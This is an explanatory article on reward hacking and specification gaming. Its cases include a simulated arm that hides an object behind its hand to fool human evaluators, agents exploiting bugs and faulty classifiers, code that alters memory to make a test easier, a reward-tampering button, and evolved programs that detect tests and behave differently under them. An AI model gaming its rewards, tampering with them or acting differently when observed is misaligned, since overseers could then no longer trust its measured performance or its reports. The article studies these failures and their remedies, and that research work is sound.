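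Letting go is risky and earns only the extra 0.2. By the same calculation as for the Lego arm, it is worthwhile only if the stack stays up more than 80 percent of the time, or somewhat less often if the arm can try again. Policies trained with this reward succeeded in 79.3 percent of simulated episodes on the five test combinations, so the bonus was evidently large enough.

The printed formula for the reward's stacking stage must contain a sign error. According to the text, the red object has to be within 1 cm of a point 4 cm above the blue one, but the formula gives the reward only if the red object is at least 3 cm below the blue one.

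### When the arm knocks the stack down and rebuilds it

With taller stacks, the arm can also undo its earlier work and collect the reward for it again. In *Good Robot!*, Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to stack four cubes and, in a separate task, to line them up in a row. The policy takes an overhead view of the scene as input and chooses a movement (push, grasp or place), a location and an angle. Placing always ends with the gripper opening, so the arm can't pass the test by holding on to a cube.

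The baseline reward gave 1 for every successful grasp, 1 for every placement that made the stack taller, and 0.1 for a push that moved something. Building a stack of four takes three grasps and three placements, which earn 6 without discounting, and then the attempt ends. But taking the top cube off an unfinished stack and putting it back also counts as a grasp and a placement. Each round earns 2, so after four rounds the arm has earned 8, more than it would have for finishing the stack.

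The researchers saw something very close to this in one run with the baseline reward, where the arm kept grasping the same object and placing it at the same spot. Although 99 percent of its grasps succeeded, none of its trials did, even after people reset the scene by hand. Hundt and colleagues don't specify whether each placement made a stack taller, so the arm may have earned reward for the whole loop or only for the grasps. Either way, it earned the grasping reward without getting any closer to a finished stack or row. At best, the baseline reward led to success in 13 percent of trials, with around 200 actions or more per trial.

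Their repair starts with a measure of progress, P, which for this task is the height of the stack divided by the height required. An action that lowers P earns nothing, and during training the researchers also reset the scene. They call this "situation removal". Other actions keep their usual reward. A second version of the repair multiplies that reward by P. In that version, if a single cube counts as a stack of one, the six actions that build a stack of four earn 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.

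Withholding the reward for taking a cube off would not be enough by itself. Suppose the stack is three cubes high and there are no resets. The arm can repeatedly take off the top cube, which earns nothing, and put it back, which earns 0.75. Finishing the stack earns 1.75, so without discounting, three rounds of this loop earn more than finishing. The reset prevents the loop by ending the attempt when the cube comes off. Heavy discounting also helps. With the discount factor of 0.65 that Hundt and colleagues report, the endless loop is worth about 0.84 and finishing is worth 1.4.

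Under this scheme, if the arm balances a second cube badly, knocks it off and later places it well, both placements still earn 0.5. A third version of the reward distinguishes them by adding to each action's reward a discounted share of the rewards for the actions that follow. The sum stops at the first action that earns nothing, and the action that completes the task counts double. A shaky placement that the arm knocks down with its next action then earns 0.5, while a solid one that leads straight to a finished stack earns about 1.7.

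The simulated results for stacks and rows together show how much the first repair achieved:

| Reward | Trials completed | Actions per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13% | 200 or more |
| Nothing for reversed progress, scene reset | 94% | About 22 |
| The same, multiplied by progress | 97% | About 20 |

These figures come from only two runs per condition. The resets also reduce the time the arm spends practising among scattered cubes, so closing the loophole may not account for the whole improvement.

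Hundt and colleagues then added a filter that rules out actions certain to fail, such as grasping at empty air. With this filter and the third version of the reward, the policy completed every stack in two simulated tests of 100 trials each. It also completed every stack on a real robot without further training, taking about 10 actions per stack, where the minimum is 6. A policy trained only on the real robot completed 82 percent of its stacks.

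### A sensor that stayed on without the stack

The program in Hundt and colleagues' experiments at least measured the stack, whereas in the "Wall Sensor Stack" case the designers only measured something they thought would require one. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) describes the task as one of eight in a simulated 3D world. The agent is a figure that walks around, sees the room in first person and moves objects with an invisible hand rather than a robot arm.

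The room contains two blocks and a sensor on the wall. A door stays open while a block touches the sensor, and the next room contains a large apple. Collecting the apple gives the reward and ends the episode. An agent can open the door by holding a block against the sensor, but then it can't go through. The designers therefore expected it to stack the blocks so that one would rest against the sensor.

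The program never checked whether one block was on top of the other. It rewarded the agent for reaching the apple, which the agent could do only through the door. The sensor controlled the door and was supposed to respond to contact with a block.

Three people recorded 100 demonstrations, using the stack as intended. Their scores averaged 8.6 with a standard deviation of 3.5, as expected if the apple was worth 10 points and they reached it in 86 of the 100 attempts.

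The agent, R2D3, learned to exploit a bug instead of building a stack. Pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way could keep the sensor active after the block was no longer touching it, so the agent could leave the sensor and walk through the open door. Gulcehre and colleagues don't explain what caused the bug. They describe the resulting scores as superhuman, but if the apple was worth 10 points, this only means that the agent reached it in more than 86 percent of its attempts.

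The demonstrations didn't prevent the exploit because the learning algorithm didn't reward the agent for resembling them. It stored them alongside recordings of the agent's own attempts and learned from both which actions led to the apple. The best results on this task came when only one in 256 training sequences was from a demonstration. Each update used 32 sequences, so a demonstration appeared on average once in every eight updates. Once the agent had found its own way through the door, its successful attempts could easily outnumber the demonstrations in training, and both led to the same apple.

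If the trick was faster than stacking, discounting also increased its relative value. The demonstrations lasted 521 frames on average, and the agent chose an action every two frames, or about 260 times. With the discount factor of 0.997, an apple reached after 260 choices is worth about 46 percent of its full value. If the trick took half as long, the apple would be worth about 68 percent. Gulcehre and colleagues don't report how long the trick took.

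The demonstrations may even have helped the agent find the bug. Without them, the same algorithm collected no reward in any of the eight tasks, despite at least 10 billion training steps on each. In two of the other tasks, the researchers found that demonstrations led the agent to spend more time handling the relevant objects. In this task, the demonstrations would have taught it to bring a block to the sensor, after which it needed only to press slightly differently.

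A policy trained only to copy the demonstrators would have been less likely to find the bug, because it gets no feedback from its own attempts. But the researchers also trained such a policy on the same demonstrations, and it failed at all eight tasks.

In the main experiment, one of five training runs learned to get the apple in this task, and the other four made no progress. Not every run, therefore, found the exploit.

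After fixing the bug, the researchers confirmed that the agent could learn to stack the blocks properly, though they don't give a success rate. They mention no change to the reward, so rewarding the agent only for the apple was probably adequate once the sensor worked. A designer who wants the agent to practise stacking could record, whenever the agent goes through the door, whether a block is touching the sensor and whether that block is resting on the other one. While the sensor was faulty, this record would have exposed the trick the first time the agent used it.

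## Grasps that only look like grasps to a human or a learned judge

A written test for even a simple stack needs many conditions, so some designers instead base the reward on a person's judgement or on a model trained to predict that judgement.

Training a robot from human judgements can save a lot of work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, but it produced much less elegant flips.

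On a physical robot, a program can't look up where an object is, so a written reward often needs extra sensors. Some goals are also hard to express as a reward even with good measurements. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) gives the example of draping a cloth over a box. When the reward was based on the gripper's distance from its goal position, the gripper moved there in a straight line, which can't drape the cloth.

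### From pairs of clips to a reward

OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method behind the backflip together, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes it in detail. A person watches two one- to two-second clips of the robot and picks the better one or calls a tie. If the person answers "can't tell", the program discards the comparison.

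A neural network called a reward model then learns to predict a reward for every step. If R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers A is

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Equal sums give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2.2 gives about 90 percent. Training adjusts the predicted rewards so that these probabilities fit the person's choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the policy learns from the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour provides new clips to compare. The person needs to judge less than 1 percent of what the robot does.

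Having people judge new clips throughout training is important. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judgements at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes led to a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on and on. If judgements continue during training, a person can see these rallies and mark them down, but this only works for failures a person can recognise on the screen.

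### The hand in front of the camera

In one OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Dharna and colleagues add that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint.

Few details of this run have been published. None of the eight simulated robotics tasks in Christiano and colleagues' paper involves grasping, so the paper's figures for clip length and number of judgements may not apply here. OpenAI didn't say in its post how often the robot used the trick or how long the robot took to learn it.

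The camera geometry would make this trick easy to find and hard to spot. If the camera is 1 m from the object, a hand 5 cm in front of the object looks only about 5 percent larger than a hand around it, which an evaluator could easily miss in a short clip. To fake a grasp, the hand only has to line up with the object as seen from the camera, and its distance along that line hardly matters. A real grasp also requires the hand to be at the right distance before the fingers close, so an untrained arm will fake a grasp by accident far more often than it will grasp anything.

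If evaluators can't tell a real grasp from a hand placed in front of the object, the reward model will learn to give both the same reward. The fake grasp can then earn more because it is quicker. If the reward is 1 per step in a 50-step episode without discounting, an arm that gets its hand in front of the object by step 10 earns 40, while one that takes 25 steps to grasp the object earns 25.

More judgements of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The method allows for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but evaluators who take a hovering hand for a grasp make the same mistake each time. The way the program selects clips for comparison may make things worse. It trains several reward models on different samples of the judgements and selects the clips on which their predictions differ most. If the evaluators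 have consistently approved of the hovering hand, the models' predictions about it will probably be similar, making the program less likely to select clips of it again.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The researchers mention no other change and don't report how well the robot grasped afterwards.

A second camera at the side would probably have been a stronger fix, because it would have shown a 5 cm gap between hand and object. The two cameras' lines of sight to the object meet only at the object, so a small hand can't hide the gap from both unless it is very close to the object.

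Better instructions for evaluators could help too. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to balance a pendulum that sometimes went off the side of the screen. The instructions told evaluators to prefer a clip with a visibly upright pendulum over one in which the pendulum was out of sight. The equivalent rule for grasping would be to prefer a clip that shows both fingers touching the object over any clip in which the hand hides them. Telling evaluators to answer "can't tell" would help less, because the program discards those comparisons and so doesn't penalize the hidden grasp. Evaluators could also be told to prefer clips in which the object rises with the hand, since a hand that isn't touching the object can't lift it.

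Some faults aren't visible from any angle. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalties for large joint torques from their robotics tasks because a person watching the robot can't see torque. Someone judging a grasp from video likewise can't see how hard the fingers squeeze, so if grip force matters, the designer has to measure it separately.

### A classifier fooled by an unfamiliar pose

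The designer can also train a judge from still images. The user supplies pictures of the finished task and of other situations, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. Its estimated probability of success serves as the reward.

In an example from Singh, an arm was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. It moved in a peculiar way and the classifier's output rose to 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The classifier had never been trained on failures of that kind.

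Since a probability can't exceed 1, an arm that really pushed the object onto the marker could earn no more per step.

The robot was probably physical, unlike the others in these cases. Singh's post is about learning on real robots, and the animation's file name in *Specification Gaming Examples* begins with "pr2", the name of a research robot. Singh doesn't say that this arm was physical, though, and a PR2 can also be simulated.

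Unlike the hovering hand, this mistake arose because the classifier had failed to learn the user's judgement, which was sound. A person looking at Singh's animation can see that the object isn't on the marker, so new labels can correct the classifier.

The first remedy in Singh's post gets these labels without asking the user. Fu, Singh and colleagues warn in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) that a policy can exploit a classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. Their method, VICE, repeatedly retrains the classifier to distinguish the user's examples of success from the policy's current behavior. Once the arm adopts an odd pose, VICE labels images of that pose as failures, and the reward for it falls.

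VICE also labels the policy's real successes as failures. This does less harm than one might expect. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of images from the user and the policy, and images of a certain kind make up a share a of the user's and a share b of the policy's. The best possible classifier gives such an image a score of

a / (a + b).

The peculiar pose never appears in the user's images, so a is zero and the pose scores zero. If all the user's images and a quarter of the policy's show the object on the marker, a real success scores 1/1.25 = 0.8. That score falls to 0.5 when the policy always succeeds, which is still much higher than the peculiar pose's score.

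VICE burdens the user with providing thousands of images of success. Singh and his collaborators therefore had the robot show the user images from its own attempts during training, and the user labeled each one as a success or not. The method then needed only about 80 images at the start and 25 to 75 of these labels, and the robot learned each task in one to four hours.

The program shows the user the images to which the classifier gives the highest probability of success. This is a good way to find exploits because an image that scores 1.0 by mistake goes to the top of the list, even if several classifiers would have agreed on that score, and the user can then reject it.

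Singh reports that the combined method solved three tasks on a real robot: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf. He doesn't describe testing it on the green object, so these results don't show how well the questions would have worked in that case.

### When small errors add up

How a designer adds up a classifier's scores can also create an exploit. Fu and colleagues let the designer choose whether success should happen at every step, at one particular step, or at least once in the episode. The last option discourages loops because repeating a success earns almost nothing. Their example of a loop is a robot vacuum cleaner that could dump its dirt and pick it up again for more reward.

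The corresponding formula combines the scores p₁, p₂, … , p_T from the individual steps into the probability of at least one success, whose logarithm is the return:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T).

Suppose an arm holds a pose that the classifier rates as 5 percent likely to be a success. Over 50 steps, the formula gives it a return of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. An arm that scores zero until the last step, then completes the task and scores 0.9, gets a lower return.

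The formula treats the 50 scores as separate chances of success, but the arm is in the same pose throughout, so a pose that fails at the first step also fails at the fiftieth. Requiring success at every step would remove this exploit, but it would also penalise legitimate attempts for the time the arm takes to reach the object. For a task such as placing a block, checking only the end of the episode is a reasonable compromise.

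Learned judges can also reward an action too soon. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) reported a case, included in Krakovna's list, in which a reward model for the video game Montezuma's Revenge rewarded an action that seemed to lead to grabbing a key but didn't. A reward model could make the same mistake in a grasping task if a clip ended just before the fingers closed.

### Generated videos of robots

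The video being judged may show a robot that exists neither in a laboratory nor in a physics simulator. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) study world models, which generate video of how a scene would change as a robot carries out a task. Developers use these models to plan robot movements or to train robots.

The policy here is the video model. It starts from noise and removes it in steps, each of which counts as an action, and it gets a reward only for the finished video. A simulated arm can exploit errors in the physics engine, but it still has to move a body through a world with definite positions and contacts. A video model can draw the block in the gripper, and there is no record of contacts to check the picture against.

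Li and colleagues trained world models with two existing judges of generated video, neither designed specifically for robot tasks. VideoAlign was trained on people's choices between pairs of videos, much like the reward model for the backflip. It gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and fit with the text. UnifiedReward-Flex reasons about each video and adapts its criteria to the context.

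The researchers found four recurring ways for a bad video to get what they consider a deceptively high score:

| Pattern | What is wrong with the video | What the judge scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual occlusion | Blur, shadows or obstructions hide physical defects | Visual quality (VideoAlign) | 0.79 out of 1 |
| Motion degradation | The robot hardly moves | Fit with the instruction (UnifiedReward-Flex) | 2.76 out of 5 |
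| Background simplification | The surroundings lose detail that is hard to generate | Visual quality (VideoAlign) | 0.80 out of 1 |
| Physical invalidation | The result superficially fits the instruction but breaks physical laws | Physics (UnifiedReward-Flex) | 3.0 out of 5 |

The two scores from VideoAlign may be accurate, since they measure only visual quality, and a video can be sharp and attractive without showing a completed task. The mistake is to reward a robot video for visual quality. The scores from UnifiedReward-Flex are harder to defend, especially the 3 out of 5 for physics in a video that breaks physical laws, though they are only middling.

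It is also unclear how far training pushed the models towards these videos. Li and colleagues report that the rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range while the videos hardly improved. If the models had learned a very effective exploit, the rewards should have risen. The four cases are good evidence that these judges overrate some bad videos, but weaker evidence that the models learned to produce them for that reason.

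### A judge that checks its own view

Li and colleagues propose a judge that works in stages. A general-purpose AI model first describes 32 frames of the video without being given the robot's task, which makes it less likely to report the intended action when the video doesn't show it. A person told to look for a grasp can make the same mistake. The program then lists what the instruction requires, and the model compares the video with that list. The model can also look again at individual frames and use software that tracks points through the video.

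The judge scores task completion (T), physical plausibility (P) and visual quality (V), each with a maximum of 1, and combines them as

(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P).

This formula alone would give 0.3 to a clean and plausible video of a robot that fails its task. Li and colleagues therefore set the reward to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed, or if the video doesn't show enough to justify any credit.

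The second rule is the relevant one for the hovering hand. It removes the advantage of hiding the evidence, but only if the judge notices that something is hidden. The evaluators in 2017 probably thought they could see a grasp, and a judge making the same mistake would not apply the rule.

The penalty for physical defects is milder. A clear video that completes the task with major physical defects has T = 1 and P = 0.25 and earns 0.53, unless the judge classes the defects as failure. A clear and plausible video of a partly completed task, with T = 0.45, scores higher, at about 0.62. But a video of a block jumping into the gripper by itself could still earn about half the reward.

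The researchers developed this judge on 100 ordinary videos and 80 videos of exploits and controls, revising it through 16 versions. They acknowledge that results on these videos don't show how well it will work on new ones, and that the tracking software can't confirm contact.

Some designers use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge a robot policy. Li and colleagues note that such models tend to do poorly outside their domain when trained for a single narrow one. When the arm is in a physics simulator, the designer can check the model's verdict against the recorded contacts and positions, but generated video has no comparable record.

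### Testing a judge without a formula

In the hovering hand case, the overlap of hand and object on a screen stood in for grasping, just as the height of a point on the brick stood in for lifting in the flipped Lego brick case. Both measures were reliable only as long as the arm behaved as expected.

A designer could have found the fault in the Lego reward by measuring the brick. There is no such check for a person's eyesight or for a classifier whose rule is spread over the weights of a neural network. The fault may also lie outside the code, since moving the camera half a metre or adding a few pictures to the training set can change which behaviour earns the reward.

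The designer has to test the judge on examples, which is easy in a simulator because it can generate failures on demand. The designer could place the hand 2, 5, 10 and 20 cm in front of the object along the camera's line of sight, render each scene, and mix the images with real grasps. If the judge can't tell the fake grasps from the real ones, the camera or the judge's training data needs to change before policy training starts.

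This only covers failures the designer has thought of, and nobody would have thought of the peculiar pose in Singh's example. It therefore helps to review some of the episodes the judge counted as successes, using a second camera or the contact data. If a tenth of those episodes are fakes, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one. On a physical robot, a person can also tug at the object to see whether the hand is holding it.

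## Whether these cases are simulation bugs or evidence about capable agents

Researchers disagree about whether these cases tell us anything about more capable systems. An arm that hides an object behind its hand, for example, may only show that someone put the camera in the wrong place. One position is that the cases are ordinary programming errors, which a designer can find by watching a video and fix with a line of code. Another is that they come from false assumptions that designers also make outside simulators. The boldest position is that any strong search will keep finding solutions its designers did not foresee.

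### Ordinary programming errors

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of the idea that these cases are just bugs, but Krakovna and colleagues state it fairly before giving their own view. Researchers who develop learning algorithms want agents that learn to achieve whatever objective they are given. If the objective is an Atari score, it doesn't matter whether the agent earns it through a loophole. On this view, an exploit is a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to do exactly what the program rewards.

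Several repairs support this position. Once Gulcehre and colleagues had fixed the bug in their wall sensor, their agent could learn to stack the blocks. OpenAI fixed the problem of its hovering hand by adding a few white lines. Dharna and colleagues describe another case, an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play the video game Pokémon Red. To make it explore, he rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had seen before. It stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. When Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

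Exploits can also expose faults that nobody has noticed. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt used evolutionary algorithms in 1997 to design controllers for braking aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost at once he got nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Feldt's experience led to early work on using evolutionary algorithms to find bugs in software.

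But one repair isn't always enough. William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which put all the atoms at a single point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team treated this as a bug and asked why the physics model hadn't caught that case. The physicists patched the model, but the search then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

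Dharna and colleagues describe a similar sequence in MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the Fetch and Lego tasks, where Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders first won by picking up a wall and running away with it forever. After the researchers enclosed the playing area, the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the edge of the playing area.

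Dharna and colleagues also answer the bug view. They say that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, though they admit it is tempting to blame the designer. They recommend distrusting a new reward function even after extensive testing. This doesn't really contradict the bug view, since the designer still made the mistake. The disagreement is about how many more mistakes to expect.

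The manipulation cases provide little evidence about that number. Popov and colleagues found three failures caused by the shaping terms in the Lego reward. For most of the other cases, the reports describe one exploit and at most one repair, but researchers often leave earlier attempts out of their papers. People can also miss the error when watching a video, as those who approved of the hovering hand did.

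### Wrong assumptions about the world

Krakovna and colleagues see the underlying problem as "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. A designer works with a simplified picture of the world, and the agent can exploit details that the picture leaves out. Their example is a system for directing traffic whose designers wrongly assume that the traffic infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. They expect designers to make more such mistakes as tasks become more complex.

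The assumption that an agent can't change its own specification also holds in a sandboxed simulator, but it can fail in the real world. There, the reward function is stored on a computer and preferences are in people's heads, and an agent may be able to influence both. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering.

A reader of the essay asked why assumptions would matter if the reward captured the task faithfully. The reply was that someone still has to implement even a perfect description of the task, and the implementation relies on assumptions about the environment. For example, the Fetch pushing reward relies on the table staying still.

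The traffic system is hypothetical, but Dharna and colleagues include two cases from physical experiments. In one, Bird and Layzell (2002) used evolution to configure a circuit board to produce a steady 25 kHz signal, after removing the capacitors that would normally set the frequency. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds that the program measured, which is only 50 cycles at the target frequency. A longer measurement might have revealed the fluctuations.

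The other case comes from a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds plasma in place with magnetic coils. A controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. The physicists were surprised that this worked and asked the team not to use the controller again. The team removed those coils from the controller's possible actions and retrained it successfully.

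False assumptions also lead to exploits in physical systems. But the tokamak repair was about as simple as removing the joint from a simulated table, which fits the bug view. The main difference is that finding the mistake with a simulated arm doesn't risk damaging real equipment.

Most of the manipulation exploits don't depend on a simulator either. A real arm can turn over a brick, push a block it was supposed to lift, or hold its hand between an object and a camera, and a program that computed the same reward from real measurements would still reward it. The clearest exception is the wall sensor that stayed on, and the gripper that a collision forced open may be another. Calling the whole group simulation bugs is therefore misleading, although most are still errors that someone could correct in the reward.

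### Search that keeps finding loopholes

Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their anecdotes that surprise is common in digital evolution and that people should expect it. Dharna and colleagues extend this conclusion to machine learning in general. They add that foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) have not ended the problem and can "supercharge" it.

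They argue in part that different methods find the same exploits. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for ground speed, and some evolved into tall, rigid bodies that simply fell over. Reinforcement learning produced very similar bodies in another simulator in 2019.

Their other comparison, between the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows and a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips, is weaker. Batra and colleagues (2024) found the humanoid's gait with a method that includes reinforcement learning. But both searches sorted gaits by foot contact, so both were set up to look for one without any. Batra and colleagues had also switched off the rule that normally ends an episode when the robot falls, because they wanted to see what would happen.

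In the cases with foundation models, the models exploited new kinds of target. In one, a language model wrote programming puzzles and another model labelled them by the skills they required. The puzzle writer began adding comments listing skills that its code didn't use, and the labeller copied its labels from the comments. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. In another case, FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs with the help of a language model, produced code that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the test easier.

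A model with broad knowledge can evidently still exploit a faulty test. The word "supercharge" implies more than that, but these anecdotes don't show whether newer systems exploit the same fault more often than older ones.

### Do stronger optimisers exploit more?

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Dharna and colleagues go further, arguing that designers can rely less on the usual constraints as the optimiser becomes more capable.

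Whether this holds for a particular reward depends partly on which behaviour scores highest. A better learner should settle on the exploit more reliably if the exploit scores highest, and should eventually give it up if the intended behaviour does. The returns below come from the worked examples in earlier sections, which use invented timings.

| Exploit | Return of the exploit | Return of the intended behaviour | Expected effect of a better learner |
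|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the hand in front of the camera | 40 | 25 | More exploitation |
| Pushing a block to a target on the table | −20 | −25 | More exploitation |
| Dragging the table, if it can move | −15 | −20 | More exploitation |
| Flipping the brick when lifting is the whole task | 135 | 120 | More exploitation |
| Flipping the brick when stacking is the task | 30 | 97.5 | Less exploitation |

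The flip in the stacking task is the best-known of these exploits, and it is the one that a better learner should abandon.

A better learner may also explore more widely and so find exploits that others miss. Dharna and colleagues' best example comes from the video game NetHack, where an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in a dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) gave their agent an extra reward for progress, based on a language model's judgements, and it succeeded in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts without leaving the first level. The agent killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so the other monsters kept changing their appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success.

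Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues speculate that their additional reward made the search more powerful. That is plausible, but the algorithms also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show that a more powerful search was the reason.

A Minecraft case in the same collection points the other way. A player can make an item appear without crafting it by closing the inventory at the right moment. The item is useless, but the reward program counted it. An agent pretrained on varied human play learned this trick. Another agent, pretrained on only the opening minutes of the game, did not, probably because it already knew how to craft the basic items properly. Fake items can't be used to make better ones, so an agent that can already make the more valuable items loses reward by taking the shortcut. As with the flipped brick, an agent that is skilled enough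 at the intended task has no reason to use the exploit.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the claim more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They kept the environment and a flawed proxy reward fixed, varied the size of the model, and compared the agents' proxy reward with their true reward, which measured what the designer wanted. As the models grew, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell. Sometimes the change came suddenly at a certain size, and the agent's behaviour typically changed in kind at the same point. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. Because of them, tests on a small model may not reveal that a slightly larger one will game the reward.

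Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training and the resolution of the agent's actions. With finer resolution, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline.

These results are more than four years old. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that model size is only one stand-in for capability and that larger models aren't always more capable. Their tasks didn't include a robot arm, and they chose rewards with known flaws, so the results don't show how often an ordinary designer's reward would have the same effect.

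If stronger optimisation makes a flawed reward more harmful, one possible response is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that discuss limiting optimisation power for this reason. Optimising less would probably have been bad advice for the Lego arm, because stopping early could have preserved the flip.

### A hidden bonus for a reaching arm

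*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) shows how an arm can find an exploit by doing its task well. The experiment uses a modified version of Reacher, a standard MuJoCo task in which an arm has to bring its tip to a target. The target appears in a random place at the start of each 50-step episode. At every step the arm loses reward in proportion to the distance between its tip and the target, and a little more for using its motors hard.

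Opryshko and colleagues deliberately added a flaw. The arm got a one-time bonus of 50 if its tip stayed inside a small region for 15 consecutive steps. The region was in the same place in every episode, but the arm's observations did not mark it. The region represented a button that a robot could hold down to tamper with its own reward.

The bonus is worth more than reaching the target. If the target is 0.2 m from the region, an arm that waits in the region for 15 steps loses about 15 × 0.2 = 3 points. But an arm moving at random is very unlikely to stay in one small place for that long. A trained arm typically discovers the bonus when a target lies inside the region, because it then goes there and stays. Opryshko and colleagues trained 10 policies with each method. Those trained with TD3, the standard learning algorithm they used, consistently found the exploit once a target had fallen in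 the region.

A rough calculation shows how this could make better learners exploit more. Training lasted 200,000 steps, or 4,000 episodes. Suppose one target in a thousand falls inside the region. If an arm learns to reach its target and stay there with 2,000 episodes left, it has an 86 percent chance of coming across the bonus. A slower learner with only 500 episodes left has a 39 percent chance. Opryshko and colleagues didn't compare faster and slower learners, so this remains a prediction.

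The researchers were testing a safeguard that compares each reward with a learned reward model's prediction. When the two differ, the safeguard trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using the current reward model and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower. In Reacher, the safeguarded arm did about as well on the intended task as an arm trained on the true reward. A simpler safeguard also worked there. The researchers trained a reward model on random movements, froze it, and had the arm learn only from its predictions.

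This partly answers Krakovna and colleagues' question of whether an agent could correct a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them. But the safeguard doesn't reject an exploit if the reward model already predicts a high reward for it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the Coast Runners boat, whose reward model would have learned that hitting targets earns points. The safeguard might also fail to reject the flipped brick, which they mention in their introduction, because an untrained arm sometimes tips a brick over by accident and the reward model could learn early on that a flipped brick earns reward.

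### What the collections leave out

Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Dharna and colleagues can show how common exploits are, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing surprising happened. The 90 submissions to the earlier collection could come from a thousand experiments or a million. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to find out how often researchers are surprised. The collections could also understate the problem, since exploits that nobody noticed, or that someone quickly fixed and forgot, aren't reported.

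Even when exploits are counted, the exploit rate depends on which runs are included. In the wall sensor task, one training run in five learned to get the apple, presumably by using the trick. The rate would then be 20 percent of all runs, or 100 percent of successful runs.

Most of the manipulation cases also lack the pattern that Pan and colleagues measured, in which the score rises while performance on the real task falls. Opryshko and colleagues define reward hacking by this pattern. If an arm learns to flip a brick but has never stacked one, its stacking performance can't fall. None of the reports describes an arm that had mastered its task and then abandoned it for an exploit.

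The policies in these cases need not have represented what their designers wanted. Training could produce the hovering hand that misled its evaluators just by reinforcing hand positions that earned approval.

Another case from Lehman and colleagues looks much like deception. Charles Ofria was evolving small programs that copied themselves. To stop them from evolving to copy faster, he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stop copying. When Ofria made those inputs match the normal ones, the programs began to perform speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some got through the test by chance. The programs needed no model of Ofria or his aims, because mutants that happened to stop copying during the test weren't deleted.

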